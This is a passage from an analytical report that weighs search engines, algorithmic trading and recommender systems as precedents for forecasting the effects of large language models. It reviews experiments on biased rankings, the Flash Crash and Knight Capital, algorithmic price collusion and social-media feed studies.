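*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read about the candidates, stated a preference, searched on an imitation search engine and stated their preference again. Some saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, some saw pages favouring the other, and a control group saw a mixture. Biased rankings shifted preferences by 20% or more, and the researchers could disguise the bias so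 that participants showed no awareness of it.

That percentage is easy to misread. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method and much the same measure for opinions on other subjects, recruiting people who said they had no strong views. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, 246 people saw biased results. Before searching, 124 of them held the view their results would favour, and afterwards 155 did. Epstein and Li report the increase of 31 as 25% of the original 124, but it is 12.6% of everyone who saw biased results. For the other two topics, they report increases of 31% (fracking) and 18% (the origins of homosexuality).

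*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* proposes a way to calculate how close an election would have to be for biased rankings to decide it. Suppose 10% of voters are undecided, 80% of those search for the candidates, and a biased ranking moves 12.6% of the searchers from one candidate to the other. About 1% of all voters would then change sides, which would change the margin by two points, more than the winning margin in many elections.

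But this assumes that the shift lasts until election day and that voters see nothing else that shifts them back. The experiments lasted one session. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, Epstein's group acknowledges that without follow-up it can't measure how long such changes last, but notes that repeated exposure might make the real effect larger. Amit Singhal, then Google's head of search, replied in 2015 that the company had never re-ranked results to manipulate people. Even if that is true, a ranking could favour a candidate without anyone intending it.

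*The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (Epstein, 2016) went much further, estimating that Google had been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25% of the world's national elections. That estimate would need evidence that Google's real rankings favoured one side in those elections, which experiments on an imitation search engine can't provide. The experiments do support the narrower conclusion that the order of results can shift the opinions of people who know little about a subject, at least for an hour. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, the same group later tested single answers from a search page and from a simulated voice assistant, which is closer to what an LLM does.

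### The memory experiments

In 2011 the psychologist Betsy Sparrow and colleagues published four experiments in *Science* on how internet access affects memory. People who expected to be able to look information up later remembered less of it but more about where to find it. In another experiment, people answered easy or hard trivia questions and then named the colour of words on a screen. After hard questions they were slower to name the colour of words like "Google", supposedly because they were already thinking of looking up the answer.

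Later experiments did not reproduce this second result. A large replication project repeated the experiment with 234 people, compared with 46 in the original, and found no significant effect. Sparrow objected that the project showed the same words repeatedly, changed a memory task that participants did alongside, and reused computer terms from 2006 that had since become obsolete. Hesselmann (2020), in *No conclusive evidence*, addressed these objections, tested 117 people and analysed the 89 who were aged 44 or younger. After hard questions, they took an average of 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to other words. The data were about five times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

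Neither replication tested the finding about what people remember, so that finding may still be right. But it comes from a laboratory, and to forecast whether LLMs will weaken people's memories, a forecaster would need records of memory from before and after search engines spread. For now, the popular belief that Google damaged our memories isn't a usable precedent.

### Writing for the ranking

Site owners adapted quickly. When engines counted words, some owners filled their pages with repeated search terms. PageRank made that less effective, so they began to create links instead. Suppose the owner of page B in the three-page example creates ten new pages that link only to B. B's score rises from 55% of A's to 79%, although nobody else has found B more useful. The search engine optimisation industry grew around such methods and legitimate ones, like clearer titles and faster pages.

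Google responded by changing its ranking. In 2011 its Panda update demoted sites that produced large amounts of thin content to attract searches, affecting about 12% of American queries by the company's estimate. The Penguin update of 2012 targeted artificial links and other spam, and affected about 3% of English queries. Site owners adapted again after each update. A forecaster who measured the quality of Google's results in 1999 would have learned little about their quality in 2010, because by then many pages existed mainly to rank well.

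Website owners are now trying to influence LLMs' answers in the same way. In 2024 Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues named the practice generative engine optimization and found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could make it up to 40% more visible in AI-written answers. Some of these additions improve the page, but owners can also add impressive statistics that mean very little. Developers will probably have to keep changing how their systems choose sources, as Google did.

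### Pointing to a source and producing an answer

Qadri and colleagues argue that one difference between search engines and LLMs limits the comparison. A search index points to a document with an address, an author and usually an institution behind it, so the reader can go back to the source. An LLM working from its training draws on patterns across an enormous body of text, and the connection to any one source is lost before it begins to answer. Qadri and colleagues therefore treat this loss of provenance as structural, and note that a claim from a peer-reviewed paper and one from a chat forum can appear in identical prose.

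LLM products increasingly search the web first and write their answers from the pages they find, with links. Qadri and colleagues reply that this reduces the loss but doesn't eliminate it. The reader still sees a rewritten version of the source, and the citation is added to a system that had already blended its material.

They are right about a model that answers from training alone. But when the system retrieves pages, a reader can open the cited page and check it, just as with a search result. How much provenance is preserved then depends largely on how often people open the links, and so far they seldom do. Using records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025, Shi and colleagues found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since many ChatGPT sessions involve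 tasks that need no source, such as drafting a letter.

Citations may also reassure people who never open them. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found that references significantly increased trust in AI search results. It also found that, among 2.8 million AI and traditional search results from 2024 and 2025, the AI results were less varied and linked less often to obscure sites.

An experiment at *The Washington Post* suggests the opposite. From October 1 to November 7, 2024, the newspaper randomly gave some readers who searched its site an AI answer citing up to five articles, above the usual results. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses 37,561 of these readers and concludes that the AI answers spread their collective attention more widely and increased the information they had in common. But both groups were searching the same newspaper's archive, so the experiment can't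 show whether AI answers narrow the range of websites people visit.

### AI answers and publishers' traffic

For two decades publishers let search engines copy their pages because the engines sent them readers. Google's AI Overviews, which are summaries on the results page, weaken that exchange. The best evidence comes from *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, for which Agarwal and Sen (2026) followed 1,065 American Chrome users for up to two weeks each in January and February 2026. They used a browser extension to remove the summaries for a randomly chosen group without leaving a gap on the page.

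Summaries appeared for about 42% of searches. On those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary results when the extension had removed the summary and 0.38 when they saw it, a reduction of 38%. Across all searches, that is about ten fewer visits to websites per hundred. Clicks on advertisements didn't change, and people with summaries didn't search more often and were no more satisfied with their searches. A revision in June put the reduction at 39.8%, according to PPC Land. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*, by Agarwal and Sen, also reports that the remaining visitors didn't stay longer on the sites they reached.

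Random assignment matters here because summaries tend to appear for questions that a summary can answer. *The Rise of AI Search* cites a median of 80% of searches ending without a click when there was a summary and 60% when there wasn't, but some of that gap would exist even without summaries. Figures for individual publishers are even harder to interpret. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but the first two years of that period came before Google introduced AI Overviews to American users generally in May 2024.

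The losses vary by site. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) found that the summaries reduced visits to Wikipedia, whereas other research it cites found that they increased engagement with the discussion site Reddit. Shi and colleagues found that sites funded by advertising received a smaller share of ChatGPT's referrals than of Google's, while reference and technical sites received a larger one.

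Chatbots may also reduce ordinary searches. In Shi and colleagues' data, households searched slightly more when they first took up ChatGPT, but 20 to 30 weeks later they were searching about 39% less than before. Since households chose when to start, other changes in their lives could explain some of the drop. A better test came in February 2025, when OpenAI gave web search to people who used ChatGPT without an account. Their ordinary searches did not detectably change overall, although households that had searched little before cut theirs by about 36%.

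Publishers can block the programs that collect pages for AI companies. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that those who did so lost traffic overall, possibly because AI answers then mentioned them less. This is weaker evidence than the experiment with summaries because publishers chose whether and when to block, but it suggests that blocking may reduce a publisher's traffic.

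### Marks on the six tests

Search has usable records for two of the outcomes to forecast, individual take-up and market concentration, and the marks differ slightly between them.

| Test | Individual take-up | Market concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Same outcome | Match: surveys recorded how many people used search | Match: shares of searches are available from about 2001 |
| Same adopter and rules | Match: individuals chose a free product | Partial match: device makers sold defaults in search, but many firms buy LLMs by contract |
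| Same range of use | Partial match: people searched on any subject, but only to find pages | Partial match: an LLM supplier can win users through many other tasks |
| Same error conditions | Partial match: users could judge the source of a result, but they rarely open an LLM's | Partial match: users may not notice that a rival makes fewer errors |
| Same feedback | Partial match: site owners adapt to both, but developers tune LLMs to more than clicks | Partial match: usage data improves both, but by different routes |
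| Similar pace of improvement | Partial match: search kept improving at one task | Mismatch: LLMs change fast enough for a rival to overtake the leader |

The search episode has a weight of 0.67 for take-up and 0.50 for concentration. Search spread while many people were still getting online, whereas LLMs reached a public that already had phones and browsers, so people will probably take up LLMs faster than they took up search. Search is a reason to watch who pays for default placement, but one case can't show how often a young market ends up with a single dominant firm.

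The history of search can't inform forecasts about employment, chains of machine error or unequal treatment, because its records don't measure them. Its evidence on opinion comes from laboratory experiments rather than deployment, and experiments on LLMs themselves would be more useful. It would mislead anyone forecasting publishers' traffic, because search engines grew by sending readers to other sites, while AI answers give readers less reason to visit those sites.

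## Algorithmic trading

Algorithmic trading means using software to decide when, where and at what price to place orders in a financial market. It has produced some of the best-documented accidents in which automated systems acted on one another's output. Credit scoring and search have no comparable records of such accidents.

### What the programs do

Some programs split large orders into many small ones. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) gives the example of a pension fund that wanted 30,000 IBM shares. The fund might once have hired a broker to stand on the exchange floor and buy a few at a time all day, to avoid driving up the price. A program now places the small orders, often aiming to match the day's average price.

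Other programs make markets. They constantly offer to buy a share at one price and to sell it at a slightly higher one, and the gap between the two is the spread. Suppose a share's midpoint price $m$ is \$45.90 and an investor pays a market maker $p$ = \$45.917. If the midpoint five minutes later, $m'$, is \$45.91, the investor's cost divides into

$$\underbrace{p-m}_{1.7\text{ cents}} = \underbrace{(p-m')}_{0.7\text{ cents}} + \underbrace{(m'-m)}_{1.0\text{ cent}}$$

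The market maker keeps the 0.7 cents but loses the other cent because it sold just before the price rose, perhaps to someone who knew more. Market makers set wider spreads when they expect to lose more this way.

A third kind of program races to act on public news. If futures on American shares fall in Chicago, market makers' offers for related assets elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast firms try to trade at the old prices while the market makers try to cancel their offers. Exchanges process messages one at a time, so someone wins even if every firm sees the news at once and has identical equipment.

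### From the trading floor to automated orders

The New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders to its floor electronically in 1976, but people on the floor still handled the trades. Algorithms' share of US trading rose from almost nothing in the late 1990s to about a third by 2007, according to Hendershott and colleagues. For the largest New York stocks, electronic messages rose from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to 250 at the end of 2005. By May 2010, about fifteen high-frequency trading accounts made up 34% of the volume in the most heavily traded US stock index future.

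Floor brokers lost much of their work. Hendershott and colleagues note that floor brokers' activity in New York declined as programs became a cheap substitute, and CME Group, which runs Chicago's main futures exchanges, closed most of its futures pits in 2015. Pit closures don't measure the change in employment, because some traders moved to screens and trading firms hired programmers. A forecaster would need to follow the individual workers, as Feigenbaum and Gross did for telephone operators.

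### The cost of trading

Spreads narrowed as algorithmic trading grew, but other changes in the market could have caused this. To isolate the effect of algorithms, Hendershott and colleagues used the New York Stock Exchange's gradual switch to automated quotes in 2003, comparing stocks that had switched with stocks still waiting. Their sample covered 1,082 stocks over eight months. Before the switch, clerks on the exchange floor typed in each stock's best prices by hand. The exchange automated quotes for six stocks on January 29, over 200 more during the next two months and the rest on May 27. Programs could react much faster to automated quotes, and message traffic in the most active stocks rose by about 50%.

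Among the largest fifth of stocks, the cost investors actually paid, measured from the midpoint, fell by 0.17 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 5% of its usual level. That saves \$1.70 on a \$100,000 purchase. The results for small stocks were inconclusive, partly because most of them made the switch on the last day, which left little to compare. Trading became cheaper because market makers lost less to better-informed traders. Market makers' revenue per trade rose, which surprised the researchers, who had expected the savings to come from fiercer competition. The abstract of the published version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), kept the main finding for large stocks.

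The staggered switch makes this strong evidence about ordinary trading days in 2003, but we can learn very little from an average spread about the rare days when nobody wants to buy.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, measured the cost of the speed races. Ordinary market data omit failed attempts to trade or cancel, so they show only a race's winner. The researchers obtained all 2.2 billion messages for 350 British stocks over 43 trading days in 2015, including the failed attempts. They counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same stock at the same price at almost the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

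The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of them. The average race was worth only about £2, but the total came to 0.53 basis points of all trading outside races. Investors paid a spread of just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17%. If the same rate held in stock markets worldwide, races would be worth about \$5 billion a year, though that is a large extrapolation from nine weeks of data from one exchange.

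Exchanges could end the races by collecting orders for a brief interval and then executing them together, which would make a lead of a few microseconds worthless. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that electronic trading has lowered costs overall, but their results suggest that it could have lowered them further if firms had not had to compete on speed.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US markets, published a joint report on the crash that September. Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reprints the report's summary.

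Investors were already nervous about European debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, futures on the S&P 500 share index, worth \$4.1 billion. The company had set its program to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. The same company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a combination of manual trading and programs that did consider price and time.

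High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon started selling them again, mostly to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. For example, if 20,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program targeting 9% of the previous minute's volume sells 1,800 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 40,000, the target rises to 3,600, even though no new investor wants to buy.

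The E-mini fell by about 3% in the four minutes to 2:45. High-frequency traders then exchanged over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

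A separate crisis in individual stocks followed. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after sharp price moves so that staff could check whether the data were wrong. So many firms paused or withdrew that some stocks had almost no genuine offers left. Orders to trade at any price were matched with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use, and shares changed hands for a penny or for \$100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. According to PLANSPONSOR's *SEC Approves, Extends New Circuit Breakers* (2010), nearly 21,000 trades were later cancelled.

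Pausing therefore had opposite effects in the two markets. The exchange paused trading for everyone at once, which gave buyers time to return. In the stock market, firms paused individually to protect themselves, which left the remaining firms with fewer others to trade with.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues) examines every E-mini transaction by more than 15,000 trading accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. It classes 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders, based on their behaviour on the earlier days. Together, the 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Their trading followed the same statistical pattern during the crash as before it. The market could fail without any program malfunctioning, and a firm that tested its own program in isolation would probably have found nothing wrong.

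The fund's share of the blame is less certain. While prices were falling, its program sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of the more than 80,000 that long-term sellers sold in total. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the market data firm Nanex argued that the fund never sent orders designed to execute immediately, while another study found that half of its orders were designed to do so. An earlier version of their paper, by Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), concluded that high-frequency traders hadn't triggered the crash but had made it worse. The official account relied partly on the same team's preliminary analysis, so it isn't fully independent of their paper.

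### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost over \$460 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a software release.

Knight was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. In 2005, its programmers had moved the part that counted how many shares an order had already bought or sold, without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

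A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When customers' orders arrived with the flag set, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Without a working count, it kept sending orders long after the customers had their shares. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, about 19,000 for each order.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but these weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a \$2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to any system that could block orders.

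The previous October, Knight had lost nearly \$7.5 million when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

The SEC's findings came from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them, but they describe the sequence of events in detail. The accident is good evidence of how much one automated error can cost. It is weaker evidence about how errors spread from one system to another, because although Knight's orders moved the prices of dozens of stocks, the SEC didn't find that other firms' systems made mistakes in response.

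### How long the rules took

Regulators acted quickly after the Flash Crash, but their more complicated measures took years.

| Measure | What happened | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers for single stocks | Trial approved, June 2010 | 1 month |
| | Extended to about 1,000 large stocks, September 2010 | 4 months |
| Controls before orders reach the market | Rule adopted, November 2010 | 6 months |
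| | Compliance required from July 2011 | 14 months |
| Price bands | Exchanges' proposal, April 2011 | 11 months |
| | Approved, May 2012 | 25 months |
| | First stocks covered, April 2013 | 35 months |

A circuit breaker halts trading in a stock after a sharp move, while a price band prevents trades too far from recent prices. WatersTechnology's *SEC Modifies 'Flash Crash' Circuit Breaker Rules* gives the limits as 5% for large stocks and 10% for others, measured against prices over the previous five minutes. The limits double around the opening and closing of the market. If a large stock has been trading at \$40, nobody can normally sell it for less than \$38. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the bands together with a revision of the older breakers that halt the whole market.

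The rule requiring brokers to block mistaken orders before they reached an exchange had been in force for over a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, mainly by listing its existing controls and confirming that they worked. The SEC fined the firm \$12 million, under 3% of what it lost in the accident. Forecasters should allow for accidents continuing after a rule takes effect, because firms may conclude that they comply without having adequate controls.

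### Prices that stay high without an agreement

Automated traders can also harm others without an accident, by learning not to compete. Suppose two sellers each earn \$80 a day at a high price and \$50 at a low one. A seller who undercuts the other earns \$120 for a day, after which the rival matches the cut and both earn \$50. The seller who undercuts therefore gains \$40 on the first day and loses \$30 every day after that. A program that learns by trial and error may learn to keep its price high for this reason, even if nobody told it to cooperate and it never communicates with its rival. Competition law may not cover this behavior, because it mostly prohibits agreements.

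Researchers presented two simulation studies of algorithmic trading at a March 2025 workshop connected with *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Foucault, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2025). Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found that trading programs that learned from their profits came to earn more than they would have under competition, without agreeing to do so or communicating. Jean-Edouard Colliard, Thierry Foucault and Stefano Lovo found that simulated market makers charged more than the competitive price, though the markup shrank as their number grew.

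In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had LLMs set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions affected how far they rose. These laboratory results show that such pricing is possible, but not how often it happens in real markets. Forecasters would also have to measure markups separately from market concentration, for instance by sellers' profit margins, because many sellers can keep prices high together.

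### What carries over to LLM agents

LLMs are unlikely to join the speed races themselves, because a one-second response takes at least 100,000 times as long as the usual winning margin. They are more likely to help with research or write trading software. Baily and Kane (2025), in *AI in the Finance Sector*, point out that trading firms used machine learning well before generative AI, and expect most gains from better AI trading to come at other traders' expense.

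The more useful comparison is with LLM agents that deal with one another outside finance. An agent that orders stock for a shop might treat a surge in orders as a sign of demand when other agents placed those orders because they also saw orders rising. The fund made a similar mistake when it treated volume as a sign that buyers were available. The shop agent's errors would probably build up over hours, which would give people more time to notice them, but only if someone was monitoring total orders across the agents.

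Shared designs could also make many agents fail at once. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the mistakes of many LLMs. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying agents from several suppliers may therefore give a firm less protection than it expects. The same year, Alejandro Lopez-Lira had LLMs trade in a simulated stock market and warned that prompts could lead many of them to act alike and make prices less stable.

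Markets for LLM agents may reward speed as well. Microsoft researchers built a simulated marketplace in 2025 where some agents shopped for customers and others sold for businesses. The shopping agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as offering better quality. If later models still have this bias, businesses will have a reason to skip checks that delay an offer. Developers could remove the bias more easily than exchanges can end their speed races. For example, they could have agents wait for several offers.

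Knight's accident is fairly directly relevant to agents that write and release software. Knight left old code in place, missed a server and attempted a repair that made things worse. These mistakes had little to do with finance, and an agent with access to live systems could make any of them. An agent could also handle many more releases than a human team. But it could carry out the second check that Knight omitted, so agents could either increase or reduce the number of accidents.

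Other features of trading have no equivalent in most uses of LLMs. A trading program has a narrow goal, its users are professionals, and its owner can see profits and losses within seconds. When trading went wrong in 2010, an exchange could halt all trading in a contract and later cancel the worst trades. No one can halt all the agents that exchange emails and purchase orders, or undo the disclosure of a confidential file. An LLM supplier could suspend its own service, but this would also cut off users whose agents were working properly and wouldn't stop models running on other people's computers.

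### Marks on the six tests

The marks below apply to forecasts of how errors could spread from one LLM agent to another when the agents make purchases, negotiate or release code without a person approving each step.

| Test | Mark |
|---|---|
| Same outcome | Match: investigators recorded how errors spread and what they cost |
| Same adopter and rules | Mismatch: regulated professionals trade on exchanges that can halt them, while almost anyone can run an agent |
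| Same range of use | Mismatch: trading programs only place and cancel orders |
| Same error conditions | Partial match: both can act faster than people can check, but trading losses show up at once and exchanges can cancel trades |
| Same feedback | Partial match: both react to rival systems, but developers don't tune LLMs mainly for trading profit |
| Similar pace of improvement | Partial match: trading became thousands of times faster within about a decade, but the task stayed much the same |

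Algorithmic trading has a weight of 0.42 in forecasts of the impact of large language models. The weight is zero for an assistant whose user reads each answer before acting on it, because a person steps in before a second system can respond.

Even for LLM agents, forecasters can't estimate a base rate from the Flash Crash and Knight Capital, because people remember those cases for how badly they turned out. The trading halts since 2010 would be a better reference class, because a written rule triggers each one whether or not it becomes famous. A forecaster would first have to remove the halts that followed genuine news, then calculate accidents per million automated orders or per year of operation, though neither unit translates easily to LLM agents.

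The history of algorithmic trading should inform forecasts only of chains of machine error, and it is a better guide to how these start and how long regulators take to respond than to how often they will occur. It shouldn't inform forecasts of how widely institutions will adopt LLMs, because the records measure algorithms' share of trading volume, and a few firms account for much of that volume. The six firms that win most races to trade first are users of the technology, so their dominance doesn't indicate how concentrated the market for LLMs will become. The closing of the trading floors is only an analogy for LLMs' effect on employment until someone traces what happened to the people who worked there.

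## Recommender systems

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos or products to show people who haven't searched for anything. They are the best-studied case of software affecting attention and opinion in everyday use. Researchers have altered the real social media feeds of tens of thousands of people and then asked about their politics, whereas the evidence on search rankings came from imitation search engines. People now also spend time with chatbots and discuss politics with them, so social media is an obvious comparison.

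### How a platform ranks a feed

When someone opens a social media app, the platform can't score every post, so it first selects a limited number of candidates. Some are recent posts from accounts the person follows. According to an essay on AI and social institutions from the Knight First Amendment Institute, the platform finds others by matching embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise each user and each item.

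A model then predicts how the person would respond to each candidate. Twitter's model in April 2023 predicted ten types of engagement, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. The platform multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results. With just three predictions, the score would be

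$$\text{score} = w_1\,P(\text{click}) + w_2\,P(\text{comment}) + w_3\,E(\text{minutes watched})$$

Suppose a platform gives a click a weight of 1 and each minute watched a weight of 0.5, and it raises the weight of a comment from 5 to 30.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a comment | Expected minutes | Score with comments at 5 | Score with comments at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday video | 30% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
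| Argument about a local election | 20% | 3% | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

The holiday video ranks above the political argument until the weight of a comment passes 10, and then the argument ranks first. The order changes even though the user's habits haven't changed and nobody at the platform decided to show more politics.

### From ratings to engagement

Early recommender systems used collaborative filtering, a term that researchers at Xerox introduced in 1992. If two people have given similar ratings to ten films, one person's rating of an eleventh helps predict the other's. Netflix offered \$1 million in 2006 to anyone who could predict its customers' ratings 10% more accurately, and paid it in 2009.

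Ratings record what people say they like, but most people rarely rate anything. Platforms can record everyone's clicks and viewing times, so they turned to predicting behaviour. YouTube began to favour watch time over clicks in 2012, and Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour interaction between people. According to internal documents that The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021, the feed's weights were one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction and 30 for a substantial comment. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expected people to spend less time on the site as a result, at least at first, according to Fortune's *People spend less time on Facebook after news feed changes* (2018). Soon after the announcement, the company reported that daily users in the United States and Canada had fallen for the first time,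 from 185 million to 184 million, in the last quarter of 2017. The announcement can't have caused that fall, because it came after the quarter had ended.

The change also affected what people wrote. In the same documents, staff of a Polish political party estimated that the new ranking had led them to increase the share of their posts that were negative from 50% to 80%.

### Filter bubbles and rabbit holes

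In 2011 the activist Eli Pariser warned that personalisation would enclose people in "filter bubbles" of material they already agreed with. By 2018 critics were also warning that YouTube led viewers step by step towards extremism. These forecasts are hard to score because researchers define the terms so differently that their results often aren't comparable, as Thorburn points out in *From filter bubbles, echo chambers, and rabbit holes to feedback loops*.

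*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's own records to examine what all active American adult users saw in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded friends, pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. Only around 7% of what the median user saw was about politics. Pariser was right that people mostly see their own side, but few Facebook users are in anything like a sealed bubble. A 2023 review, *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, adds that online echo chambers are smaller than offline ones.

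The records don't show how much of this pattern the ranking caused. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*, by a co-author of an earlier Facebook study, reports that the study attributed exposure more to users' choices than to algorithms. Critics replied that Facebook also recommends friends, so the choices weren't entirely the users' own.

Audits of YouTube mostly failed to find the predicted path to extremism. Chen and colleagues (2023) recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans. A small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment accounted for most views of extremist channels. They often subscribed to these channels or reached them through links on other sites, and people who didn't subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended. Haroon and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 automated accounts on videos with different political leanings. Recommendations from conspiracy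 and far-right channels became more common as the accounts watched more, but never exceeded 2.5% of the total.

Automated accounts can overstate the influence of recommendations because they follow them more consistently than people do, while a study of real viewers in 2020 can understate it because it can't show how they came to subscribe to their channels. YouTube had changed its system in 2019 to recommend less borderline material, so the audits don't rule out a stronger effect before then.

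### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to randomly assign people to different feeds. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave the treatment group a feed with the newest posts first in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*. Around 40,000 people took part across Facebook and Instagram, according to the news report *Social media use falls if algorithm-based feeds removed, study finds* (2023).

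People with chronological feeds spent much less time on both platforms. They spent more on TikTok, YouTube and Reddit, according to Savchuk (2023) in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*. In their Facebook feeds, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half, according to Iyer (2023) in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. Over three months, the chronological feed did not significantly change people's positions on issues, political knowledge or affective polarization (dislike of the other party).

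Nyhan and colleagues tested the filter bubble more directly. Between late September and late December, they cut the share of content from like-minded sources in 23,377 Facebook users' feeds from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably, and the study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. People also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. In a third experiment, removing reshared posts reduced people's knowledge of the news but not their polarization.

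Meta paid for the research but could not block publication. Iyer quotes an outside observer who called the studies rigorous but criticised Meta for setting the agenda. Frances Haugen, the former employee who leaked the internal documents, objected to the timing. She argued that by the autumn of 2020 thousands of users had already joined enormous groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed too (Stars and Stripes, 2023).

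### Experiments on Twitter and X

Milli and colleagues compared the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023 with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users rated all the tweets without knowing which list each came from. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other side (0.24), and reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents (0.17).

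Users also said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it. They slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. In Twitter's own tests, ranking had made people spend more time on the site. People can therefore spend more time with a product while valuing part of it less, which matters for any system that developers tune on user behaviour.

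Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced anger, partisanship and hostility. But partisanship fell mainly because users saw fewer tweets from the other side, and hostility fell mainly because they saw less of it directed at their own side, while hostility towards opponents hardly changed. The study had only about twenty tweets per person to reorder, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better.

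People gave these ratings immediately after reading each tweet. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, looked for an effect that lasted at least until the next day. Their study, published in *Science* in 2025, covered 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) in the summer of 2024. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which identified posts expressing attitudes such as partisan hatred or support for undemocratic practices. For seven days, the extension moved these posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others.

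On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder. Stanford University (2025) describes two points as equal to about three years of change in the US population, but the national change lasted and nobody has shown that this one did. The 95% confidence interval for the warmer group runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. Anger and sadness changed while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. Still, the two groups moved in opposite directions by similar amounts, which would be unlikely if the posts had no effect.

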